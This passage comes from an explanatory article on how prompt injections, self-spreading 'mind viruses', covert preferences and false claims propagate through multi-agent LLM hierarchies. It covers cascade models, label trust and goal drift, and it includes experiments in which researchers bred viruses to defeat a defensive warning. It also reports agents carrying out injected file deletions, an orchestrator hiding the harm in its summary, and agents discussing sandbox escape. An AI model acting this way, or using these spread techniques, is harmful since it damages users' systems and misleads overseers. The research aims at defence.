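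Idle agents were easier to infect than busy ones, especially if their standing instructions were blank. Work protected agents mainly by distracting them, since a carrier would return to its unfinished project and forget to pass the virus on. Telling agents that their messages came through a social network also protected them, because it made them more suspicious, but giving them a strong personality did not.

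Many of the viruses, whatever their subject, shared a strange style, with talk of consciousness, persistence and resonance. Most of this style came from the model that wrote them. Removing it usually made harmful ideologies spread less well, but had little consistent effect on the action viruses. A filter that looked for such language would therefore miss some of the viruses that do concrete damage.

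### A one-paragraph warning

The strongest protection, which also took the least effort, was a short paragraph that Papadopoulos and colleagues added to the agents' standing instructions. It warned the agents about ideas that spread themselves and told them to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. No action virus spread among agents with this warning, and some of them persuaded the carrier to remove the virus from its own files.

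The researchers then bred viruses to defeat the warning, testing more than 150 texts on Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one could spread at all, and it made a single hop about 5 percent of the time and never went further. The viruses probably failed because they depend on an explicit request to be copied, which is what the warning describes. A text that hides the request or makes the agent ignore its standing instructions might still work. The breeding method was fairly simple, so its failure is only moderate evidence that a more skilled attacker would fail.

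The warning would not stop an ordinary injection that needs only one agent. It might also interfere with legitimate work, since a team lead has to receive instructions and pass them on. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues study this trade-off between security and collaboration in simulations where an attacker has compromised one member of a team.

### Failure on social feeds

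Papadopoulos and colleagues could not get a mind virus to spread in a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that seems ideal for one. To spread the virus, an agent had to pick it up from a post, save it, and later write a new post that infected the next agent. After extensive searching, the researchers found no text that infected a second agent, even when the content was harmless and the agents' standing instructions were blank. Some texts infected the first agent, but that agent's own post mixed the virus with ideas from other posts, and the diluted version did not infect the next agent.

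The researchers had partial success only when they added conventional malware. In this version, running an installation script automatically overwrote an agent's standing instructions, so the agent did not have to copy anything faithfully. The virus then spread across one hop about 60 percent of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5 percent with GPT-5.4. It did not work on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers did not test longer chains.

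They also searched posts on the real Moltbook up to March 18, 2026. After removing one large spam campaign, they had about 700,000 posts, of which roughly 2,000 appeared to be attempts to start something like a mind virus. In nearly every case, one or a few accounts had written most of the related posts, and activity soon died down when those accounts stopped. Some agents did follow a request to repost, but there was no sign that their posts led other agents to do the same. The closest to an exception was Crustafarianism, a mock religion that lasted slightly longer, possibly because people were promoting it too.

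The search began with keywords for explicit requests to spread or obey something, so it could have missed subtler cases, and the data end in March. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes 18,000 messages from self-identified OpenAI agents, but agents can leave each other advice that nobody copies.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are currently a limited threat. In many of today's systems, all the agents share one machine, so an attacker who controls one agent already has access to that machine and doesn't need to spread further. That would change if the agent with the permissions the attacker needs were several hops inside an organization, as the orchestrator is in the purchasing system. Cleanup could also be difficult once many agents were infected, because any agent still infected could reinfect those that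 had been reset.

### Influence without an overt message

All of these viruses contain explicit statements of what agents should believe or do. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a preference could spread without any agent mentioning it. The test relied on the fact that prompting a language model to favor a particular number can make it more likely to favor something unrelated, such as an animal. Researchers do not fully understand why.

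The team tried every three-digit number on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, and picked the ten numbers that most promoted each of ten animals. They told the first agent in a chain of six to love one of these numbers and spread its enthusiasm. Each agent talked to the next, and the researchers then asked every agent for its favorite animal. They discarded the few conversations in which an agent named the target animal.

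The effect weakened with distance but did not always vanish. The first agent named lions 427 times as often as the model normally does, and the sixth agent 3.1 times as often. Part of this increase came from talking about numbers at all, since randomly chosen numbers also made "lion" more common. The selected numbers made "lion" 20 times as common as random numbers did in the first agent, and about twice as common in the last. The difference from random numbers was still statistically significant for six of the ten animals at the fourth agent and for three at the sixth.

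Weckbecker and colleagues also looked for numbers that made a model more or less truthful on questions about common misconceptions. In a chain of three agents, accuracy differed between the two groups of numbers by an average of 1.0 percentage point for the first agent, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. By comparison, explicitly telling the model to be misaligned lowered its accuracy by about 15 points.

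A warning about self-copying instructions would probably not catch this kind of influence, because nothing in the messages tells an agent to prefer lions. But the influence can spread only if the number is visible in the messages. A team lead summarizing a report on pumps would have little reason to keep an irrelevant number, and omitting it should stop the spread. The link between a number and an animal is also specific to each model, so a hierarchy that mixes models should be harder to influence. The researchers controlled the first agent's system prompt, which the author of a web page normally cannot do. They suspect that a prompt injection could have the same effect but have not tested it.

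Covert traits can also pass between models through training data. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) warns that if a system becomes corrupted this way, it may be impossible to trace the failure to any single model.

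## Why later agents believe earlier ones

The invented failure rate on the poisoned page works if the agents above the ninth reader believe it, even though it contains no instruction to obey or request to be copied. Those agents may believe it more firmly than the reader did. The figure may reach them without any sign that it came from a company trying to sell pumps. They may also have seen other agents accept it, and an agent that sees what others have concluded can have good reason to set aside its own evidence.

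### A stranger's claim becomes a colleague's finding

The ninth reader finds the figure on the maker's own website, but its team lead sees it in a report from the reader, an agent the lead appointed. Agents tend to drop a claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and who passed it on, early in retelling, along with any hedges. Without that record, the lead can judge the figure only by the reader's reputation.

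Suppose that 60 percent of the figures pump makers publish about their products are accurate, and that reader agents copy figures correctly 98 percent of the time. If a reader reports that "the maker's website gives a failure rate of 0.2 percent," the lead agent should be about 59 percent confident in the number. If the reader reports only "failure rate: 0.2 percent," the lead may rely on the reader's record instead and be 98 percent confident. That record shows only that the reader copies accurately, which is no evidence that the website's figure is true.

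Missing sources can also make one claim look like several. One subagent might take the figure from the maker's website and another from a trade magazine that copied it from there. If the claim starts at even odds and each source is right 70 percent of the time, two independent confirmations raise the probability to 84 percent, while two copies of one source raise it only to 70 percent. An orchestrator that receives only the two figures cannot tell whether they are independent.

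### Trust in labels and roles

An orchestrator that cannot see where a finding came from may judge it by who reported it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in 1,890 tasks. In each task, an orchestrator could choose among four subagents for a job that contained a trap, such as a web page with an injected instruction or an add-on that would delete files. The researchers secretly told one subagent to ignore the risk, carry out the attack or seek control of the work, while the other three served the user. The orchestrator could not change files itself, so every change went through a subagent it had authorized.

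The orchestrator usually saw a label for each subagent, such as its model name or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family. In some tasks the researchers swapped the labels without changing the models behind them. They collected 27,826 valid runs across 16 combinations of orchestrator model and agent program.

When evidence from another subagent contradicted the risky advice, orchestrators still took the advice or let the risky subagent do the work in 72 percent of cases on average, ranging from 48 to 100 percent across the 16 systems. In one of the three agent programs, when orchestrators could choose whom to consult, no evidence against any subagent's response appeared in 73 percent of tasks. The problem could also go unnoticed when the final result was good. Kimi-K3 left less harm behind than any other orchestrator in that program, yet it kept the risky subagent in charge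 in 92 percent of the contradicted cases.

Labels had a larger effect on which responses the orchestrator obtained than on the resulting action. The orchestrator obtained the risky response in 25.9 percent of tasks with truthful family labels and 74.6 percent with reversed ones. The risky response determined the action in 18 percent of tasks with truthful labels and 25 percent with reversed ones. The researchers did not test every label setting with every combination of models, so part of these differences may come from the models.

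An accurate label of a subagent's model family can also mislead an orchestrator. In one run, the orchestrator, GPT-5.6-Luna, asked a subagent from its own family to document an add-on and gave it permission to edit files. A reviewer from another family found that the add-on still contained a working injection. The orchestrator sent the review back to the first subagent, which left the injection in place and reported the job complete. More generally, when a correction came from a subagent in the same family as the one it contradicted, the orchestrator kept preferring the risky response in 24 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent when the correction came from another family. Giving more weight to a model from another family may be sensible, since two copies of one model may share a mistake, but the label is weak evidence about whether a particular claim is true.

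Orchestrators can also trust a subagent too much because of its role. In another run, a user asked for Python advice from a local page, which contained an injected instruction to delete a file. The first subagent fetched the page and deleted the file. The orchestrator then assigned a second subagent to verify the work. This verifier fetched the page independently, confirmed the title, the headings and all nine topics, and also carried out the deletion. The orchestrator accepted both reports and gave the user a confident summary that did not mention the missing file. The researchers had hidden all model identities in this run, so the orchestrator could not have trusted the verifier because of its brand name. The verifier described the page's content correctly, but its check did not cover the harm caused by following the page's instruction.

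Mao and colleagues tested two remedies for misplaced trust in labels, using Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, and the orchestrator missed fewer risks in all three agent programs. But the harm remaining at the end of the task fell in only one program and rose slightly in the other two. Proving that the labels were genuine increased the final harm in all three, although the change in one was negligible. Proof of which model wrote a report does not show whether its content came from a laboratory, a competitor or an attacker.

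The experiment is harsher than the purchasing example in one respect, because its risky subagent had secret orders, while the ninth reader might be honest and have merely read the wrong page. An AI model also judged the runs, though it agreed with human experts on 93 percent of a sample when deciding whether the risky subagent had kept control.

### When copying becomes rational

Agents can end up trusting one another too much even if none of them is biased. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can happen to people who reason perfectly. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year.

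Suppose agents decide, one after another, whether a manufacturer's pumps are reliable. At the start, the two answers are equally likely. Each agent runs its own check, which gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, independently of the other checks. It also sees every earlier verdict, but not the results of the earlier checks. Each agent's only goal is to answer correctly.

1. Agent 1 has nothing else to go on, so its verdict matches its check.
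2. Agent 2 can work out what agent 1's check showed. If its own check agrees, it gives the same verdict. If not, the two checks cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. Agent 3 may see two verdicts of "reliable". Agent 1's check must have been favorable, and agent 2's probably was. The chance of two such verdicts is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595 if the pumps are reliable and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195 if they are not. The verdicts alone therefore make it 75 percent likely that the pumps are reliable. If agent 3's own check is unfavorable, the probability falls to 57 percent, which is still above half. Agent 3 says "reliable" whatever its check shows.
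4. Agent 4 knows that agent 3 would have said "reliable" in any case, so it learns nothing from that verdict. It is in the same position as agent 3 and does the same, as does every agent after it.

If the first two verdicts agree, an information cascade begins at agent 3, and from then on no agent's choice depends on its own evidence. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out, and agent 3 is in the same position as agent 1.

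Each pair of agents has a 59.5 percent chance of starting a correct cascade, a 19.5 percent chance of starting a wrong one, and a 21 percent chance of starting neither, which leaves the next pair with the same odds. The line ends in a correct cascade with probability 0.595/0.79, or 75.3 percent, and in a wrong one with probability 24.7 percent. One agent alone would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so even a line of a thousand agents is only slightly more accurate. After ten agents, the chance that no cascade has begun is below 0.1 percent.

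The agents together have much better evidence than this. If nine of them gave their verdicts without seeing one another's, a majority vote would be wrong only 10 percent of the time.

| How often each check is right | One agent wrong | Long line of agents wrong | Majority of nine independent agents wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 27% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
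| 90% | 10% | 6% | 0.1% |

Better-informed agents can make the result worse if they go first. Suppose agent 1's check is right 71 percent of the time and everyone knows it. When their checks disagree, agent 2 now defers to agent 1 instead of tossing a coin, because agent 1's check is slightly better. Every later agent defers too, so the whole line depends on one check and is wrong 29 percent of the time instead of 25. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, mentions an old safeguard against this. Judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in inverse order of seniority, so that junior judges could not follow senior ones. A company reverses that order when it lets its strongest model give the first opinion.

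In Banerjee's model, each person names a point on a line and gains only if it is exactly right. Some people have a clue, which is either the true point or pure noise, and they cannot tell which. Later people have a reason to copy an earlier answer exactly, because it might be right and a slightly different one almost certainly isn't. Similarly, an agent that doubts the failure rate of 0.2 percent has no reason to report 0.25 percent instead. It can repeat the figure, flag it or find a better source.

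### Why a small amount of new evidence can break a cascade

A long cascade contains very little evidence, even though it looks like overwhelming agreement. After a thousand agents have called the pumps reliable, the probability that they are right is still only 75 percent, because every agent after the second copied the earlier ones.

Suppose that a laboratory publishes an unfavorable test, which is also right 70 percent of the time. The probability that the pumps are reliable falls to 57 percent. The next agent whose own check is unfavorable puts the probability at 36 percent and reports "unreliable". One modest piece of public evidence is enough to make agents use their own checks again, even after a thousand earlier verdicts.

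This fragility depends on agents knowing that most of the verdicts are copies. An agent that mistook twenty copies for twenty independent checks would regard the matter as settled, and a single laboratory test would not change its mind. A cascade can therefore be harder to break if the record lists twenty verdicts without noting which agents had seen earlier ones.

Agents that rely more on their own evidence help those that come later. If every agent in the example followed its own check instead of tossing a coin, the line would end in a wrong cascade 16 percent of the time rather than 25 percent. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) considers a line in which some agents, at random, reveal what their own check showed, and later agents do not know which ones did. If such agents appear at suitable rates, wrong cascades still break and later agents learn the truth.

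Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, model a line of agents in which a language model reads a text and a separate Bayesian component makes the decision. They prove that the line eventually forms a cascade, even if the agents share a finite number of private observations. This is compatible with the 2017 result, because in that model new evidence can keep arriving indefinitely. The proof applies to agents with an explicit Bayesian component, so it does not show that ordinary language models reason this way.

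### Fake agents in the line

In the basic model every agent is honest. Suppose instead that the pumps are unreliable and an attacker controls agent 1, which always says "reliable". If the other agents don't suspect anything, the probability of a wrong cascade rises from 25 to 74 percent. Agent 2 endorses the false verdict 65 percent of the time, either because its own check is wrong or because its check is right but the coin toss goes the other way, and its endorsement is enough to start the cascade.

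*Observational Learning with Fake Agents* (Poojary and Berry, 2020) studies a line of buyers in which fake ones appear at random and always recommend the product. Honest buyers know the share of fakes but not which buyers are fake, so they give "buy" less weight. They give "don't buy" full weight because only honest buyers say it. More fakes can therefore hurt the attacker. When buyers' signals about the product are right 70 percent of the time, a bad product ends in a "buy" cascade about 37 percent of the time if the share of fakes is just under 31 percent. Just above that share, the rate drops to about 21 percent. A "buy" now counts for less than half as much as a "don't buy", so it takes three in a row, rather than two, to start a "buy" cascade.

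The same suspicion also hurts good products, whose chance of ending in a "buy" cascade falls at that point from about 85 to 76 percent. The defense also depends on knowing how many fakes there are. If 31 percent were fake and the honest buyers took every recommendation at face value, the bad product would end in a "buy" cascade about 54 percent of the time. An orchestrator rarely knows what share of its subagents have read poisoned pages, so the 54 percent figure may be the most relevant to agent systems. A later paper, *Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents* (2024), adds a second group of fakes that push the opposite choice.

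An attacker's position can matter as much as the number of agents it controls. *Deception in Social Learning* (2021) simulates a group of 15 agents, four of them malicious, trying to work out which of two hypotheses is true. The honest agents find the truth when the network is random, but the same attack misleads the group when the network is a star with a malicious agent at the center, connecting all the others.

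### Which agent hierarchies can form cascades

The nine readers in the purchasing system cannot form a cascade among themselves, because none of them sees the others' verdicts. A lead that receives three reports at once gets three opinions that did not influence one another.

A chain of summaries meets one condition for a cascade, since each agent sees a conclusion without most of the evidence behind it. But agents in the cascade model also have evidence of their own to ignore. A lead that has read nothing except its readers' reports has none, so when it passes on a false figure it is relaying the figure rather than joining a cascade. The danger of a cascade arises when agents that could check for themselves read earlier conclusions first. This can happen in several common designs:

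- an orchestrator runs its readers one at a time and tells each what the last one concluded
- a reviewer opens the source page only after reading the report it is supposed to review
- subagents add their verdicts to a shared file that later subagents read before starting work

The order in which agents work and which other agents they can see both matter. *Enabling Asymptotic Truth Learning in a Social Network* (2024) studies networks in which each agent sees only the neighbors that have already decided. Whether nearly all the agents end up right depends on both the network's shape and the order in which they decide. In the third design above, asking subagents to write their own verdicts before opening the file would take little extra work and keep the verdicts independent.

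Agents write reports rather than just "reliable" or "unreliable", which should help prevent cascades. According to the 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues, agents do not fall into a cascade if each choice varies at least slightly with the agent's own evidence, because later agents can then infer that evidence. The next agent learns more from "probably reliable, though one test was poor" than from "reliable". But once agents drop the hedge in retelling, the report becomes a yes-or-no verdict.

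A coarse confidence scale may be no better. The review gives an example in which agents can choose 0, ½ or 1. The truth is either 0 or 1, and the penalty is the square of the error. If each agent's check is right 70 percent of the time, a definite answer has an expected penalty of 0.3 and the middle answer a penalty of 0.25. The first agent therefore chooses ½ whatever its check shows, and so does every later agent. Subagents that must rate their findings as "low", "medium" or "high" might all settle on "medium" in the same way, and the orchestrator would learn nothing from them.

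### Songs, counts and runaway popularity

These are models of ideal reasoners, and language models might follow earlier agents more or less than the theory predicts. The largest test so far copies Music Lab, a well-known experiment on people. Salganik, Dodds and Watts put participants into separate online markets with the same 48 unfamiliar songs. In most of the markets, participants could see how often others had downloaded each song, and different songs became hits in different markets.

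Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, ran an experiment with 168,480 agents based on 13 language models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each model had one "independent" world, where agents could not see others' choices, and 16 separate worlds with social influence. Under weak influence, agents saw how many earlier agents in the same world had recommended each song, with the titles in random order. Under strong influence, they saw the same counts with the most recommended songs listed first.

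The researchers measured how far the recommendations in each influenced world diverged from those in the independent one. The average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models that reason before answering diverged much less than the others. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, diverged more than eight times as far. Models that scored higher on a general capability index also tended to diverge less.

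Early choices had lasting effects. For all 13 models, when influence was strong, the preferences of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent world did. Part of the reason is that popularity affected both which songs an agent chose to read and whether it then recommended them. Good lyrics could not help a song that nobody opened. The same could happen to a reliable pump maker if agents choose which websites to open from a list that shows earlier agents' favorites.

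Human listeners gradually corrected themselves. In 15 of the 16 human markets with social influence, popularity matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the language models, some worlds moved towards independent judgment and others away from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The stronger models were less susceptible to influence, but this did not guarantee that they would correct themselves. The models might have done so in longer runs, but the researchers did not test this.

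The experiment with agents is only roughly comparable to the one with people. Human participants listened to songs by real bands, chose how many to sample and could download them, whereas the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four. Hashemi and colleagues did not run the agents' version with people. Each population of agents used a single model, and the strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the best available. Songs have no correct answer, so the experiment shows that agents depart from independent judgment, not that they become less accurate. An agent might also reasonably treat popularity as part of what makes a song worth recommending, but it has less reason to do so for a question such as whether a pump fails.

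### Predicting a cascade from one agent

If herding depends on how individual agents respond to others, developers might be able to predict it by testing one agent. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tried this with a simulated social network. They showed an agent a political post, told it how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, and asked whether it would share it. They asked 200 times for each combination of numbers to estimate the probability of sharing. They used these probabilities to predict how far posts would spread among 1,000 agents and compared the predictions with full simulations.

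The predictions were accurate, including the point at which a post began to reach most of the network, but only if the measurements accounted for how many accounts an agent followed. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1 percent of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the rate was between 20 and 94 percent, depending on the post. Rules based only on the fraction of contacts who had shared a post treat these two cases alike, and their predictions failed, especially in networks where some agents had many more contacts than others.

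Whether agents shared a post also depended on its content. When one of three contacts had shared a post, agents shared the one about gun rights 82 percent of the time and each of the other three at most 23 percent of the time. A developer therefore cannot measure an agent's tendency to follow others in one setting and assume it holds in every other. A team lead with three subagents and an orchestrator with 125 might respond quite differently to the same level of agreement, even if they run the same model.

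All of the agents ran Mistral 7B, a small open model, with a prompt to maximize engagement on social media and no memory of earlier decisions. The numbers are unlikely to carry over to a frontier model doing research, but the method might, since anyone can show an orchestrator "2 of 10 subagents agree" and "20 of 100 subagents agree" and compare its answers.

### Vote counts and conversations

Some reported herding may come from the way researchers present other agents' opinions. In an experiment by Cho and colleagues, a model answered a multiple-choice question after reading how many other agents had chosen each option. *The PIMMUR Principles* objects that no other agents took part and that the single model was reacting to numbers the researchers had made up. It also argues that the format was so close to classic conformity experiments that the model might recognize the test and behave as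 expected. The paper supports this concern with a test in which six recent models, given the instructions from published conformity studies, identified the studies' purpose about 84 percent of the time.

*The PIMMUR Principles* reran the experiment as a round-table discussion, where the agent had to infer the others' opinions from what they wrote. Herding fell significantly and disappeared in some configurations. The paper concludes that the original effect was probably an artifact of the method, but the average difference is too small to support that conclusion. The odds that an agent changed its answer were about 1.5 times as high in the original design, so if half the agents changed their answers there, about 39 percent would still do so in the discussion.

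The objection is weaker for the songs experiment because real agents produced the counts, although the agents still saw totals rather than messages and might have recognized the design. Real agent hierarchies can also include this format, as they can the instructions in the telephone game. An orchestrator may well read that seven of nine subagents recommend a maker, and if that format makes the orchestrator more likely to follow the majority, the effect is real for that system.

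Cascade theory suggests another way discussion might reduce herding. Agents that talk can give their reasons, which include some of the evidence that a count leaves out. The replication did not test whether this explains its result. A direct test would compare three versions of the same reports: one with only the verdicts, one that adds the reasons, and one that also names the source of each claim.

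## How entry point and network shape change the outcome

The nine readers in the purchasing system are at the bottom of the hierarchy, so anything injected through the poisoned page has to pass upward in their reports to reach other agents. If the orchestrator opens the page itself, perhaps to learn some terms before it writes the tasks, it can pass whatever it accepts from the page down in task messages, which subagents exist to carry out. A request to email the budget looks like part of the job when it comes in a task from the parent agent, though it would look odd in a report about pumps. A reader also can't compare the task with the purchasing manager's request, because it never saw that request.

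Suppose the relay rate is 0.3 for a hop upward and 0.9 for a hop downward. Content that starts at the ninth reader reaches 0.4 other agents on average, if no agent sends it back down. Content that starts at the orchestrator reaches 10 of the other 12. The 0.9 is only an assumption, but several experiments suggest that agents are more easily misled by agents above them. But strangers have far better access to the bottom of a hierarchy, where agents read the web, than to the top.

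### A faulty worker and a faulty planner

In an early comparison, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made one agent faulty in each of six multi-agent systems. They either rewrote the agent's role description so that it would make subtle mistakes or altered its messages directly. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, models from 2022 to 2024, and tested the systems on coding, arithmetic, translation and judging the quality of texts.

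Performance fell by 23.7 percent in systems where agents passed work along a line, by 10.5 percent where agents talked as equals, and by 5.5 percent where a higher-level agent judged the work of others. Huang and colleagues attribute the smallest drop to the higher-level agent seeing several versions of the same answer. The team leads in the purchasing system lack that advantage because each of their readers opens a different page.

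In the hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was always a subordinate, so the result shows that a sound supervisor can make up for a bad worker, but not what happens when the supervisor is faulty. The researchers tested a fault in the agent that assigns the work, the planner, only in one linear system and one pair of equals. These two systems scored 22.0 and 25.3 out of 100 on coding when the planner was faulty, and 26.8 and 29.3 when the agent that writes the code was faulty. The faulty planner did more harm in both systems, but the difference was only seven or eight problems out of 164, which is weak evidence on its own.

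### Taking over another agent's history

Some subagents receive more than a task message. A fork in Claude Code, for example, inherits its parent's history, bad decisions included.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested how such a history affects the agent that continues it. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund and had standing instructions to maximize profit, but received emails and news items pressing them to invest in low-emission companies instead. A drift score ranged from 0, with all the money in stocks that fit the goal, to 1, with all of it in stocks that did not. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models stayed close to 0.

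After GPT-4o-mini had drifted, the newer models took over the fund and ran it for ten more steps under the same pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when they started fresh, mostly moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

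In another test, the fund's instructions were to minimize emissions for a set period and then go back to maximizing profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the fund through that period and for ten steps afterwards, and then a newer model took over. When the emissions period had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to a score of 0. Most of the others followed the right goal when investing new money, which they put into profitable stocks, but they kept the environmental stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought.

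A correction from above can also fail when the history is long. The researchers let models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed their standing instructions to the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the history they were following was their own. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately.

It is hard to predict which models will inherit drift. Qwen3-235B usually obeyed its standing instructions when a user message openly contradicted them, yet it was among the models most susceptible to an inherited history. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always sided with the user in those conflicts but resisted drift better in several other tests. The setting also matters, since most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini when the task was to order emergency room patients by insurance status. Menon and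 colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than running a fund.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the test of inherited drift under pressure used a single GPT-4o-mini history. The results apply most directly to forks and to agents that take over a long job. An ordinary subagent would not receive the history, but a parent that has drifted also writes the task message, so the subagent would receive the wrong goal and have nothing to check it against. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) shows that new subagents can also inherit a compromised parent's memory, including malicious instructions.

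### Five agents in five networks

To isolate the effect of entry point, researchers have to inject the same content at different places and keep everything else fixed. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) did this with groups of five agents that all ran the same model. The agents answered yes-or-no questions about whether a person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years, or would return to hospital within 30 days. Each question covered 1,000 people, and every agent saw the person's full record.

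| Network | How the agents exchange answers | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | All five answer alone, then revise twice after reading the other four | Majority vote |
| Mesh | The same, but each agent reads only three others | Majority vote |
| Star | The center answers, the other four answer after reading it, and the center answers again after reading them | The center |
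| Chain | Each agent reads only the previous agent's answer | The fifth agent |
| Cycle | As in the chain, but the first agent answers again after reading the fifth | The first agent |

In some runs, the researchers replaced an agent's answer with "yes" for every man and "no" for every woman, and gave a crude stereotype as the reason. That agent behaved normally in any later round. The researchers counted how many later decisions differed from those in a matching run without the replacement.

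In the star network, entry point mattered more than the number of biased answers. With Qwen3-8B, a biased first answer from the center changed about 27 percent of the other agents' decisions and about 22 percent of the center's own final decisions. Biased answers from one, two or three of the four outer agents changed almost none of the center's decisions. When all four gave biased answers, the center changed its decision in about 13.5 percent of cases.

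The center could read the person's record and had already answered the question once, two advantages that a real orchestrator may lack. The orchestrator in the purchasing system, for example, has no pump data except what its leads report. The outer agents were unusually exposed to the center's influence because it gave them its own answer before they had formed one. An orchestrator that sends out a question without a tentative answer would give its agents less to copy.

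In the chain, biased answers changed fewer later decisions when they entered early. For Gemma-4-26B-A4B, replacing the first agent's answer changed 17 percent of later decisions on average, and replacing the fourth agent's changed 30 percent. The first figure averages over four later agents and the second covers only one, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, an early entry leaves more agents to dilute the bias before the final decision.

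This dilution differs from the losses in a chain of summaries. Every agent in the experiment could return to the record and judge it again, so a longer chain meant more reviews of the evidence. The chain result therefore suggests that depth helps when agents at each layer recheck the sources, but it provides little evidence about hierarchies in which they do not.

### Disruption without adoption

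In the chain and the cycle, Gemma-4-26B-A4B moved away from the injected answers more often than towards them, so the 17 and 30 percent figures are not evidence that it adopted the bias. A biased "no" for a woman could turn a later agent's "no" into a "yes", the opposite of what the attacker intended.

Other models behaved differently. Qwen3-8B adopted the bias, and its decisions became less fair. When the researchers injected random answers instead, its decisions still changed often but not towards the injected answers, so the stereotype itself seems to have influenced them. Gemma-4-12B changed many decisions in the chain and the cycle, but in no consistent direction. In the chain, a biased answer from the fourth agent reversed the model's final decision in up to 20 percent of cases. A standard measure of the gap between men and women barely changed, so a company monitoring only that gap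 would have missed these reversals.

Some models also changed their answers without any injection. Two clean runs of Qwen3.5-9B could differ in 16 to 39 percent of decisions, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change after an injection came from the bias.

### Why an extra paraphrase made the bias stronger

In the cycle, an extra hop can increase a biased answer's influence. With Qwen3-8B, the first agent's final decision changed in about 14 percent of cases when the fifth agent gave it the biased answer directly. The decision changed in about 28 percent of cases when the fourth agent gave the biased answer to the fifth, which then wrote its own answer and sent that to the first. The same pattern appeared for all three questions.

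Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the first agent could recognize and discount a blatant stereotype, but not a paraphrase. The written reasons from Qwen3-8B support this. Agents that reversed a correct decision seldom repeated the stereotype, and some explicitly rejected reasoning from gender. Instead, they reinterpreted the record. They no longer accepted the same capital gains and education as enough to suggest a high income for women, but accepted weaker evidence for men. The next agent would have seen an ordinary argument about education and income.

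Huang and colleagues also found that blatant errors can do less harm than subtle ones. Some of their systems improved after an injection, because an obvious bug led one agent to send the code back and the revision also fixed an older, unnoticed bug.

This explanation is untested, and it depends on the injected reason being crude. A subtle false claim raises few suspicions, so paraphrasing would help it less. But many real injections are crude at the entry point. If the ninth reader opens a page full of capital letters and demands, and the page influences its judgment of the pumps, the team lead will receive a sober paragraph about the maker's reliability.

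### When an error feeds on itself

Messages in these networks made at most a few rounds. In systems that run longer, an error can return to the agents that spread it and gain support on the way. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this as an epidemic. In each round, an agent that holds the error passes it to each agent that reads its messages with probability β, the spread rate. An agent that holds the error drops it with probability δ, the correction rate. While few agents hold the error, it grows if

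βρ > δ

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the network. This number measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. Suppose that every agent forwards everything it receives to everyone who reads its messages. In a network with feedback, the number of copies eventually multiplies by the same factor per round, on average, and that factor is ρ.

In a star of five agents with messages going both ways, one copy of an error at the center becomes four copies at the outer agents, which send all four back. The number of copies quadruples every two rounds, so ρ is 2. If all five agents read one another, each copy becomes four in a single round, and ρ is 4. With a spread rate of 10 percent and a correction rate of 30 percent, the error dies out in the star, where the spread rate times ρ is 0.2 (below 0.3), and grows in the fully connected group, where it is 0.4 (above 0.3).

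We can use the same rule to compare different ways of connecting the purchasing system's thirteen agents. In its tree, a team lead with one copy sends it to the orchestrator and three readers. In the next round, the orchestrator sends a copy to each of the three leads and each reader sends one back to its lead, so one copy at a lead becomes six after two rounds. The number of copies therefore grows by a factor of the square root of 6, or about 2.45, per round.

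| Thirteen agents | Largest eigenvalue | Growth per round (β = 0.1, δ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | × 0.70 |
| Tree with three leads and nine readers | 2.45 | × 0.94 |
| Star with twelve readers | 3.46 | × 1.05 |
| Everyone reads everyone | 12 | × 1.90 |

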